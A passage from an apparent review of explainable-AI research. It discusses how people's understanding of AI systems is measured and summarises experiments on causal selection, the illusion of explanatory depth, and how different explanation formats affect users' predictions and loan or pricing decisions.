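Abilities later in the list tend to demand more, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. A person may have a more demanding ability without an easier one. For example, an engineer could explain a loan refusal step by step but not know enough about lending to judge whether it was reasonable.

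People can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes the outputs. Suppose everyone with a guarantor happens to apply through the bank's university branch, and nobody else does. A clerk who believes that the bank favours that branch will be right about 99 applicants in 100. But if he advises a refused applicant to move her application there, the decision won't change. A forward test on ordinary applicants would not expose his mistake, but a counterfactual test that changed only the branch would. The problem also occurs in experiments. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some participants predicted an AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern.

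A person can follow the right procedure without understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes this objection to simulatability, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling the symbols. Similarly, a bank employee given the instruction "output 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1" could get every decision right without knowing that x2 stood for a guarantor, or even that the decisions were about loans. The objection counts more heavily against Lipton's sense of simulatability, since the employee does exactly what that definition requires.

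The opposite case is someone who knows the rule but can't compute it. An auditor may have the complete formula for a credit score that adds up 200 weighted items. She can say with certainty that the applicant's postcode is not among them, but she can't predict a score in her head, so she would do badly, or at least slowly, in a forward test. With a calculator she would do very well, which means that her first test result mostly reflected her mental arithmetic.

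Speith and colleagues describe prediction as reasoning from conditions to a likely outcome, and intervention as reasoning back from a chosen outcome to the changes that would produce it. With the loan rule, the two are equally easy. But if a system used twenty yes-or-no facts, a refused applicant would have 20 single changes and 190 pairs to consider. She might be able to predict the effect of any one of them and still not know which to try first. So the original counterfactual test, where participants must find the change themselves, comes closer to testing control than the version in which the experimenter supplies it. A multiple-choice test falls between the two, since participants can try each option in turn.

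Some forms of control don't depend on prediction. Speith and colleagues point out that people can notice when a system's output is inadequate without being able to predict it. For example, anyone can see that labelling a photo of a cat "lorry" is a mistake. Prediction matters more for errors that are hard to see in the output, because a user who knows where a system tends to fail will know which outputs to check.

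Speith and colleagues discuss several objections to defining understanding by abilities. Someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it, or might seem to explain it while only parroting an explanation. They answer that parroting is not really explaining and lucky guessing is not really predicting, and that experimenters can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict a range of counterfactual cases. They concede that abilities might still be fallible signs of understanding, and say they are offering a useful working concept, not a definition of understanding. This position is reasonable for researchers who have to measure something, but it means that a high score on one test is evidence of only one ability.

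*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formalizes their view as the condition that a person understands something if and only if they have one or more of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, this is very easy to satisfy, since an applicant who could read the word "refused" and do nothing else would understand the decision. It would be more useful to name the ability each user needs, such as intervening for an applicant or assessing for a complaints officer.

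### Simulatability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the system, whereas simulatability also depends on the reader. A prediction test can still identify some unfaithful explanations. Hase and colleagues note that researchers had mostly judged written explanations by how closely they resembled human ones. Suppose the correct answer is A and the system answers B. An explanation supporting A would resemble a human one and score well, even though it can't be why the system answered B. In a simulation test, the same explanation would lead participants to wrongly predict A.

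Other unfaithful explanations would pass. A loan system might refuse everyone from one poor district and give their low income as the reason. If nearly everyone in the district has a low income, and hardly anyone elsewhere does, users who believe the explanations will predict nearly every decision correctly. To reveal the real reason, the experimenter would have to include a well-paid applicant from the district, and would know to do that only if they already suspected that the district mattered.

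A faithful explanation can also fail to help. A printout of all 200 weights in the credit score would be perfectly faithful, but few people could use it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations with different properties in a synthetic study. Faithful explanations worked best for detecting whether a model used forbidden features. Robust ones, which change little between similar inputs, worked best for counterfactual simulation. Faithful explanations and sparse ones, which mention few features, worked equally well for forward simulation, except under time pressure, when sparse ones worked better. An auditor checking for a forbidden postcode would therefore want a different explanation from a loan officer with a queue of applicants.

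## Psychology experiments on everyday explanation

Psychologists usually study explanation with ordinary events, such as a fire or a game of chance. In most of these experiments, the researchers make up the rule connecting causes to outcomes, so they can check participants' conclusions against it. The disadvantages are that the invented systems are tiny and the explanations come from people rather than AI systems.

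### Which cause people choose

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the stories that Icard and colleagues used to test their formula for causal strength. A professor can get new computers only if two university committees approve her application. The budget committee either almost always approves applications or almost never does. Both committees approve, and participants rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the budget committee's approval caused her to get the computers.

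Across four stories about rare and common events, the average rating was 5.58 for a rare event and 4.58 for a common one when the outcome required both causes. When either cause was enough, the averages were 3.89 for the rare event and 4.67 for the common one. In stories that required both causes, breaking a rule had a larger effect than rarity, raising ratings by more than two points.

Blame may account for part of that larger effect. The rule-breaker's advantage was smaller in one of the rule-breaking stories where the outcome was good (a car started). Icard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit a good outcome to someone who behaved badly.

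Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, tested whether the same pattern appears when there is no one to blame. In their animations, two billiard balls rolled towards a third, and each had to get past a blocker. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the AND version, the third ball went through a gate only if both balls hit it, and in the OR version one hit was enough. Participants watched ten clips, then saw both balls get through and chose which one explained the result. They tended to choose the ball that was less likely to get through in the AND version and the more likely one in the OR version. Since people don't blame billiard balls, blame alone can't explain the pattern.

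These experiments compared rare events with common ones but did not show how ratings change in between. Morris and colleagues measured this with a casino game. A player named Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes. To win a dollar, he needs green from the left box and blue from the right. The chance of each varied from 10% to 100% in steps of 10, which gave 100 versions of the game. Joe always drew both and won. In the first experiment, 999 people rated how much they agreed that the green ball caused the win, and most of them rated five versions. Another 1,013 people rated a game in which either ball was enough to win.

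Again as expected, people rated the green ball as more of a cause when it was rarer under the AND rule, and as less of a cause when it was rarer under the OR rule. Scores from the formula of Icard and colleagues correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 in the AND game and 0.64 in the OR game. No other model that Morris and colleagues tested did better in the AND game, and none did nearly as well in the OR game.

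The formula predicted ratings poorly when one of the draws was certain. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the trend in the AND game implied that a green ball that Joe was certain to draw would be rated between 0.41 and 0.44, but its actual rating was 0.27. The chance of drawing a blue ball also stopped affecting the green ball's rating once the green draw was certain. According to the formula, that chance should have mattered most in this case, because the strength of a certain green draw equals the chance of a blue one.

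The correlation measure from Quillien and Lucas fits these results better. If Joe always draws green, drawing green can't be correlated with winning, however likely the blue ball is. In the OR game, people rated the green ball lower when the blue ball was more common, which the measure also fits but the formula doesn't.

An AI system may likewise depend on a feature that every input shares. If the bank lends only to people with a bank account, and every applicant has one, a person explaining an approval would almost certainly leave the account out. Other features may be neither rare nor certain. In the AND game, rarity had a much weaker effect when the chance of a green ball was between 30% and 80%. If half of a bank's applicants had guarantors and 60% had incomes, its loan officers would probably have no strong preference between the two causes.

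In the casino game, participants rated one of only two causes, and Gerstenberg and Icard made people choose a single ball. *Plural Causes* proposes that people can also select pairs of causes, contrary to the standard assumption that they select only single ones. In its example, someone eats cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie, and gets a stomach ache because two desserts are too many. "The cake and the pie" seems a better answer than either alone. People might also say "her income and her guarantor" when asked why an applicant got the loan, if the experiment let them. Forced-choice experiments therefore show which cause people prefer, but not how many they would mention.

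### What listeners infer from the choice

A loan applicant who hears "because you have a guarantor" could in theory infer that the bank also requires an income. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested whether people make such inferences. They used the billiard balls and an animated version of the story about Billy, Suzy and the motion detector, in which the boss had told one of them to stay away from the office.

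The first experiment kept 154 of 210 participants, after excluding those who failed checks of whether they had understood the set-up. It had two parts:

1. Participants watched both causes occur and chose one to explain the outcome. Under the AND rule, 89% chose the abnormal cause, meaning the unlikely ball or the person who should have stayed away. Under the OR rule, 32% did.
2. Participants then read that someone called Ben had watched a similar scene and named one of the causes. They knew whether the rule was AND or OR, but not which cause was abnormal. They moved a slider to show whether they thought Ben had named the normal cause (0) or the abnormal one (100).

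The average answer was 85 under the AND rule, so people were fairly sure that Ben had named the abnormal cause. Under the OR rule the average was 41, so they leaned only slightly towards the normal cause. Their own choices were also less consistent under the OR rule.

The second experiment, with 143 participants after exclusions, more closely resembles learning about an AI system. Participants knew which cause was abnormal, but the researchers hid the part of the picture that showed whether the rule was AND or OR. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the rule was AND, the average answer was 74 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one.

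These answers are close to what probability theory recommends. When the participants in this experiment chose causes themselves, they picked the abnormal one 87% of the time under the AND rule and 33% under the OR rule. Suppose a listener begins with even odds and hears the abnormal cause:

P(AND) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

A listener who assumed that the loan officer followed the formula of Icard and colleagues would have been 89% sure of the AND rule. Real people choose causes less consistently than the formula predicts, so the listener should be less confident.

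Participants seem to have asked themselves what they would have said in Ben's place. Eighty of the 143 chose the abnormal cause under the AND rule and the normal cause under the OR rule. This group's average answers differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named. Another 44 chose the abnormal cause under both rules, and their average answers differed by only 31 points.

Kirfel and colleagues assume that the speaker is cooperative, knows what happened and uses "because" in the normal way. A program that prints the feature with the largest score does not always choose the cause a person would, but in principle it doesn't have to. Kirfel and colleagues observe that if everyone preferred the opposite causes, listeners could still make all the same inferences. The program would need to choose causes consistently, and its users would need to know how it chose them.

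The experiments also made the inference easy, since participants chose between two possible rules and had passed a test on the set-up. Users of an AI system rarely have so few possibilities to consider, and nobody checks that they understand the inputs.

In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) showed participants the outcomes of random draws from urns and asked them to work out the rule that produced them. Some participants were also told which draws had caused the outcome, based on the kind of judgments people make when they select causes. They came significantly closer to the true rule than participants who saw only the outcomes or who received other explanations of which draws were causally relevant. This is good evidence that a narrow answer can improve a mental model. It also suggests that the way an explainer chooses causes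 matters.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) presents a formal model of how listeners learn so much from short answers. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she was in Rome. Bob knows that she could have tanned from sunshine in Rome or from another source, such as a tanning salon. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon would leave her tanned. Being in Rome contributed to the tan in only two of them, and Rome was sunny in both. Bob can therefore conclude that Rome was sunny, although Alice never mentioned the weather.

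This first step uses only the literal meaning of "because". The model then adds a speaker who chooses her words by predicting how this literal listener would interpret them, and a second listener who assumes she chose her words this way. Harding and colleagues argue that known effects of norms on causal judgments follow from this exchange. Icard and colleagues had explained these effects by how people imagine alternatives, without reference to conversation. The newer account is a model, not an experiment, so it does not settle the disagreement, but it does show why the same explanation can work for one user and fail for another. For example, if Bob already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, Alice's answer would leave him as puzzled as before.

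Hitchcock and Knobe suggested that people name good targets for intervention. If so, a listener may also learn what to change without learning the rule. Kirfel and colleagues take the best target to be the cause that most affects the chance of the outcome. In the loan example, the table compares the share of applicants the bank would approve if nobody had a given feature with the share it would approve if everybody did.

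| Rule | Feature | Nobody has it | Everybody has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Guarantor | 0% | 90% |
| AND | Income | 0% | 10% |
| OR | Guarantor | 90% | 100% |
| OR | Income | 10% | 100% |

People would tend to name the feature that makes more difference, which is the guarantor under the AND rule and the income under the OR rule. Someone who heard "because of the guarantor" could conclude that guarantors are worth having, even if she had no idea whether the bank also required an income. She would gain some control over the outcome even with a very poor mental model. But having a guarantor helps only on average, and under the AND rule it would not help an applicant who has no income.

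Kirfel and colleagues also offer a possible reason why people choose less consistently under the OR rule. Naming the abnormal cause is often more informative, since a listener can take the normal one for granted. Under the AND rule, the abnormal cause is also the better place to intervene, but under the OR rule the normal cause is, so the two considerations conflict.

### Explaining as a way to find the rule

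Listeners in the experiments above received explanations from someone else. Other research tests whether doing the explaining themselves helps participants learn a general pattern.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010) asked people to study eight robots from two categories. Body shape was an obvious clue to a robot's category but identified it correctly for only six of the eight. Foot shape was harder to notice but identified it for all of them. One group explained why each robot belonged to its category, and another described each robot. People who explained discovered the rule about feet more often.

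Describing is a good comparison because it also requires people to pay attention to every robot, so the difference probably comes from what explaining demands. Someone can describe a robot with the wrong body shape, but to explain its category they need a rule that fits it. Similarly, a person watching the loan system might believe that a guarantor is enough. If she had to explain every decision, she would be unable to explain why the applicant with a guarantor was refused, and might then notice the missing income.

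Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, conclude that producing explanations affects which hypotheses learners come up with, but not how they evaluate them. If so, the benefit may not carry over to users who read an AI system's explanation, because the system has already come up with the hypothesis. These users could still gain more than the people in the experiment if the explanation told them the right rule, but an experiment in which people write explanations can't show how well people learn from reading them. The experiment better supports a design that asks users to explain an output themselves before they see the system's explanation.

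Looking for a general rule can also mislead people. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two experiments, one on categories of artefacts and one on categories of people, in which a pattern had exceptions. Explaining made participants learn the categories less well, because it encouraged them to apply the pattern to cases it did not fit.

The two findings are compatible because in both studies explaining led people to look for a broad pattern. This helped when a pattern covered every case and hurt when the best available pattern had exceptions. Suppose the bank required an income and a guarantor from everyone except its own employees, whom it judged case by case. A user who explained each decision to herself would probably learn the main rule quickly, but might then make wrong predictions about employees with some confidence. Large neural networks can have many such exceptions, and a user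 who wants to catch a system's errors may need to remember them more than the rule.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

People may also believe they can explain something when they can't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale for rating understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
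2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with a causal chain to connect the steps.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism that required real understanding, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully account for it. Later researchers found the same illusion in children and in both expert and novice adults.

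The drop may partly reflect what people thought the question meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. In its example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves work. A person may have a good functional model of a device and mistake it for a structural one. Easy access to answers may add to the confusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

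Researchers could use this procedure to study how well users understand AI systems. A user who rates her understanding right after reading an explanation has not had to reproduce it, so she has had little chance to notice what she doesn't understand. Researchers could ask her to write down how the system reaches its decisions and then rate her understanding again. A large drop would suggest that her first rating was too high. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because a user who was confident in a wrong account could write it out fluently without noticing any errors.

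Neither rating measures how well she can predict the system. Most people can say what will happen when they pull a zip, even if they can't explain how the teeth lock together.

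## Experiments on how many causes users are shown, and which

The psychology experiments showed that a well-chosen cause can help people work out an invented rule. Experiments with AI systems test whether showing people fewer causes, or different ones, helps them with tasks such as pricing an apartment or approving a loan. Researchers measure which explanations people prefer, how quickly people use them, and how well people then predict the system's output or make decisions with its help. A person may do well at one of these last two tasks and not the other. For example, a loan officer who knows that the system refuses everyone without a guarantor can predict that it will refuse a millionaire who has none, but may still wrongly go along with the refusal.

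### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the fixed amounts, and others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

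The two-feature model used only two features, so its short list of causes was complete. The experiments therefore show whether people do better when there are few causes to know about. They don't quite test causal selection, in which somebody leaves causes out.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, the others went through twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

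On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output best. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model predicted worst, behind even those who saw a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same result in their next experiment. Showing people how a model works may therefore help them predict its output only if the model uses few features.

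Being better able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use the model better. The model was more accurate on average than the participants, so copying it would have improved their accuracy. But those who saw the workings of the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

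The model overpriced the last two apartments. It ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and one of these apartments had three bathrooms and a single bedroom. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the prediction. Participants who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box, even though they could see the amount added per bathroom and should have been well placed to notice the problem.

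The other unusual apartment was real and had two bathrooms and one bedroom. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one, and among those with a model, people who saw the model's workings did worse than those who didn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, gave much the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

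weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, a person who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people gave no more weight to the two-feature model with visible workings than to the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the workings did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may already have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms while making their own estimates.

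Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price, which may have raised their own estimates.

The fourth experiment tested these ideas with 800 people and the two-feature model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't, as before, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between the groups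 was no longer significant.

This fits the idea that people had overlooked the unusual layout. But the message also asked them to take the layout into account, so it could have helped someone who had noticed the bathrooms and assumed that the model knew better. Either way, a warning about unusual cases seems easy to add to a system that shows how it works.

The number of features did not strongly affect whether people caught mistakes. Seeing the model's workings made people less likely to catch them, even when the model used only two features. The number of bedrooms was useful for catching mistakes, but the two-feature model did not use it. A list of causes does not draw attention to what a system ignores, although users may need to know this to catch its errors.

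The workings can still help someone who is looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at the amount per bathroom, saw that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and used this to choose the unusual apartments. They also noticed in a pilot study that people who saw the two-feature model's workings began to give estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. These people had apparently learned the amounts and applied them to new apartments. Learning the amounts is a sign of a good mental model, but it also explains how people could come to share the model's mistakes.

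### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Explanations with the same number of features can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied this with written rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien. A rule might say that an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it rains, should get dairy or vegetables. Because the rules were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

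With the rule in front of them, participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked one the system had made, or said whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts a reader had to work through.

New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about 1 second, and each extra item in a recommendation added about 2 seconds. The effects of extra lines and items were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Repeating a condition made no reliable difference in either setting.

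Giving a concept a name also slowed people down. For example, a bank could define a "sound" applicant as one with a steady income and no missed payments, then write "approve sound applicants who have a guarantor" and "send other sound applicants to a manager". It could instead write out the income and payment conditions in both rules. In the alien experiments, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts than with conditions written out.

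Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. They suggest that definitions may make a rule harder to scan. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) suggests that the cause might be fluency, or how easily people process information. The experiment's design may also have mattered, because every question concerned a different alien and participants had little chance to get used to a concept. A loan officer who deals with "sound" applicants every day would probably find the short version faster.

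None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people may have dealt with harder rules by taking more time. A rushed loan officer might make mistakes instead. However, participants were less accurate, and usually slower, when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to choose a recommendation.

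People mostly rated the rules as easier to use when they could use them faster. This is some evidence that preferences can reflect how well an explanation works, but Lage and colleagues warn that faster participants also earned more per hour, which may have influenced their ratings. The study excluded more than half of its 900 recruits, mostly because they failed the practice questions, so ordinary users might have had more trouble with the rules.

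The whole rule stayed on the screen, so participants could answer by reading and applying it. The results therefore show how well people could follow a procedure, which is simulatability in Lipton's original sense, but they provide little evidence of what people would remember the next day.

More detail can also change how much people rely on a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support systems by Bussone and colleagues, which found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

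### Comparing the case with another one

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people actually favour contrastive explanations, as theories of contrast suggest. In surveys from 2022, 698 people each read one of six stories in which an AI system refused a loan, diagnosed a patient, predicted a late arrival or recommended a film. They then ranked six explanations, which for a refused loan would run roughly as follows:

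- Complete: all the factors behind the refusal.
- Counterfactual: what the applicant would have needed to get the loan.
- Contrast with another person: how she differs from someone who got a loan.
- Contrast with the past: how she differs from herself when she last got a loan.
- Short comparison with a similar case: the main thing she has in common with someone else the bank refused.
- Full comparison with a similar case: everything relevant that she has in common with that person.

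Across all the stories combined, people ranked the complete explanation highest overall and for understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and sufficient detail. This counts against the idea that people always prefer a short, contrastive answer. In the loan story, however, the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular. In the story about a late arrival, the contrast with the traveller's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

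One likely reason for the loan result is that a refused applicant wants to know what to change. Some participants said they liked counterfactuals and contrasts with other people because they could apply these explanations to their own lives. Seventeen people wrote that they liked comparisons with typical or similar people, but fourteen did not want to be compared with others.

The ranking method may have favoured the complete explanation. Participants saw all six explanations together, so they could see what the short ones left out. An applicant who receives only a short explanation cannot make that comparison and might be satisfied with it. Participants felt that the complete explanation helped them understand more, but they found it easier to tell important information from unimportant information in most of the shorter ones. The surveys did not test whether participants actually understood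 more, as Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured how accurate people's decisions were. They note that most earlier studies had compared feature attributions with examples and had found conflicting results. In one of these studies, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that examples improved people's predictions of income when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, feature attributions tended to make people rely on it too much. Few earlier studies had included counterfactuals or rules.

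Cau and Spano divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's predictions without explanations, and the other four also saw examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided whether to accept or reject eight more loan applications. The AI was correct on 63% of the applications, although the screen listed its accuracy as 83%.

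In the main test, no type of explanation significantly improved decisions at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). In a later analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right, counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy. People also reported less mental effort with counterfactuals when the AI was right.

In that analysis, counterfactuals had a positive effect of 0.87 on the log odds of a correct decision, with an adjustment of −0.84 for cases where the AI was right. If the first number describes cases where the AI was wrong, as is usual in such models, then counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision in those cases and made almost no difference in the others. They would then have helped people mainly by getting them to reject bad advice. Cau and Spano put more emphasis on another result, that counterfactuals led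 people to rely more on correct predictions. Since they did not plan these analyses in advance, another experiment should check both results.

Despite this possible benefit, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. One person commented that the explanation included many changes but helped show which facts mattered most. A bank that chose its explanations by asking users which were clearest might therefore reject the kind that most improves their decisions, although the gain in accuracy is still uncertain.

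Deciding on real loans is also a different task from predicting what the AI will recommend. Someone who rejects a bad recommendation gets the loan decision right, but may not have expected the AI to make that recommendation. Cau and Spano's results are therefore more relevant to catching errors than to building a general mental model of the system.

### Choosing causes that people find relevant

A program can also shorten a feature attribution by asking people which features matter to them. Lai and colleagues proposed a framework for such selective explanations in 2023. Ahn and Alikhani describe it as drawing on research about abnormality, relevance, and changeability, the last of which means preferring causes that a person can do something about. In the experiments, letting users contribute to the explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI. This result concerns behaviour, so it is stronger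 evidence than a finding that users like selective explanations.

Filtering by relevance could also hide what users need to see. In Ahn and Alikhani's surveys, some readers judged explanations by whether they named features the readers already thought important. In the loan story, 17 people mentioned employment this way and 17 mentioned annual income. Suppose the bank's system used postcodes and an applicant thought postcodes had nothing to do with lending. A filter built from her beliefs could remove the postcode and leave her satisfied with a misleading explanation. The same filter would be harmless if the system depended on the features she expected.

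The features available for selection also depend on the attribution method. Swamy's thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five explanation methods on models that predict how students will do in online courses. The methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. Expert educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do but disagreed about which to trust. Choosing the causes that people find most relevant does not show which method was right about the model.

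The thesis also presents iLLuMinaTE, which uses a language model to turn the output of explanation methods into feedback students can act on. In one study, 114 university students evaluated how actionable its mid-semester feedback was. Their opinions matter because students will probably ignore advice they can't use, but advice can seem actionable even if it concerns something that had little effect on the prediction or on the student's learning.

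Another approach is to build the model only from features that people understand, so that there are no others to hide. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate features in two datasets, one about customers who leave a telephone company and one about smoking. Their procedure picks the ten features most useful for prediction, keeps the five that people say they understand best, and trains a model on those.

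The resulting models still classified cases well. An explanation of such a model can be short without leaving out any causes, as with the two-feature apartment model. The explanations look easier to understand, but Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested them with users. The ratings also record how well people think they understand each feature. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth gives some reason to doubt those ratings, especially for familiar features such as a credit score, which many people have heard of but few could calculate.

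### Adding a hidden cause

Sometimes a short explanation leaves the user with a question that one more cause would answer. A semi-factual explanation tells a user about a change that would have left the output the same. For example, the bank might tell an applicant who has no guarantor, "Even if you doubled your income, we would still refuse you." She learns that a higher income won't help, but she doesn't learn what would unless the bank adds "because you have no guarantor."

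Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, developed a method for choosing the added cause. In their example, a man with a credit score of 550 asks for $20,000 and gets it, and the program finds that he could have had $65,000. The method works in three steps:

1. It finds a case with the same outcome where one feature is very different and the others are similar. Here, the loan amount rises from $20,000 to $65,000.
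2. It moves from the original case to the new one in small steps and calculates how much each feature supports the outcome at each step, using a relative of SHAP.
3. It checks that the changed feature supports the outcome less and less, and names the feature whose support grows most. Here, that is the credit score, even though the score itself stays at 550.

The man then learns that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair. Aryal and Keane call the credit score a hidden feature because an ordinary semi-factual doesn't include it.

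In one test, 15 people each read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations. They chose the one with the hidden feature 69% of the time when the bank had approved the loan and 80% of the time when it had refused. The preference seems clear, but the sample was very small. If the statistical tests treated the choices as independent, they probably overstated the certainty of the result, because choices by the same person tend to be alike.

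The longer explanation also contained everything in the shorter one. Participants may have liked having any reason, rather than the particular one the method found. To check this, researchers could add the hidden feature to one explanation and a less important feature to another. If people liked both equally, their preference would be weak evidence that the method picks good causes.

A second test, with another 15 people, left the hidden feature out of every explanation. It compared semi-factuals that the method rated as good with ones it rated as bad. The good ones involved a larger change to the main feature, and people chose them 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor is involved even when the explanation doesn't mention it. A simpler possibility is that people find big changes more useful to hear about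 than small ones.

Neither test asked people to predict another decision or improve an application. This matters because semi-factuals can also change what people believe about causes. Aryal and Keane cite research by McCloy and Byrne showing that "even if" statements weaken people's belief that a factor caused an outcome. An applicant who hears that doubling her income wouldn't help might conclude that income never matters. Naming the missing guarantor could prevent this mistake or lead her to think that a guarantor is all she needs.

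### Which choices have been tested on which outcomes

The experiments tested different ways of limiting or choosing causes, and most of them did not measure all the outcomes that matter to users.

| What the researchers varied | What people preferred | Speed or effort | What people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features, with workings shown (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Slightly more confidence in one experiment, none in another | Not compared | Better predictions of the model, but no closer following of good advice |
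| Fewer new concepts (Lage and colleagues) | Rated easier to use | Faster | No significant difference |
| Contrast with another person (Ahn and Alikhani) | Popular for a refused loan, but the complete explanation won overall | Rated effort only | Not tested |
| Counterfactuals (Cau and Spano) | Harder to understand than feature attributions | Less effort when the AI was right | Better loan decisions, but only in an unplanned analysis |
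| An added hidden feature (Aryal and Keane) | Preferred | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these five studies varied whether people saw the abnormal cause or the normal one while keeping the system and the length of the explanation the same. Navarre and colleagues came closer with their urns, where participants learned more about the rule from the causes that people tend to select. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the loan system, telling one group that an applicant got the loan because of her guarantor and another that she got it because of her income. Both groups would then predict what the system would do with an applicant who had a guarantor and no income.

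## Experiments in which people predict a system's outputs

A neural network that classifies photographs is much harder to learn than the simple rule the urns followed in Navarre and colleagues' experiment. Researchers have used simulation tests to find out whether explanations help people predict such systems. People can learn a good deal from the outputs themselves, and explanations have added to this in some experiments but not in others.

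### What people learn from the outputs alone

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well 280 online workers could predict the behavior of a neural network that answers questions about photographs. Each worker trained on 50 photographs and was tested on another 50, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted which of 1,000 possible answers it would give.

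Some groups saw the network's actual answer after each training prediction. This feedback raised their accuracy at predicting failures from 63% to 76%, and at predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%. Always guessing the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so people had learned more than which answer was most common. They noticed, for instance, that the network was bad at counting people and relied on the general look of the scene.

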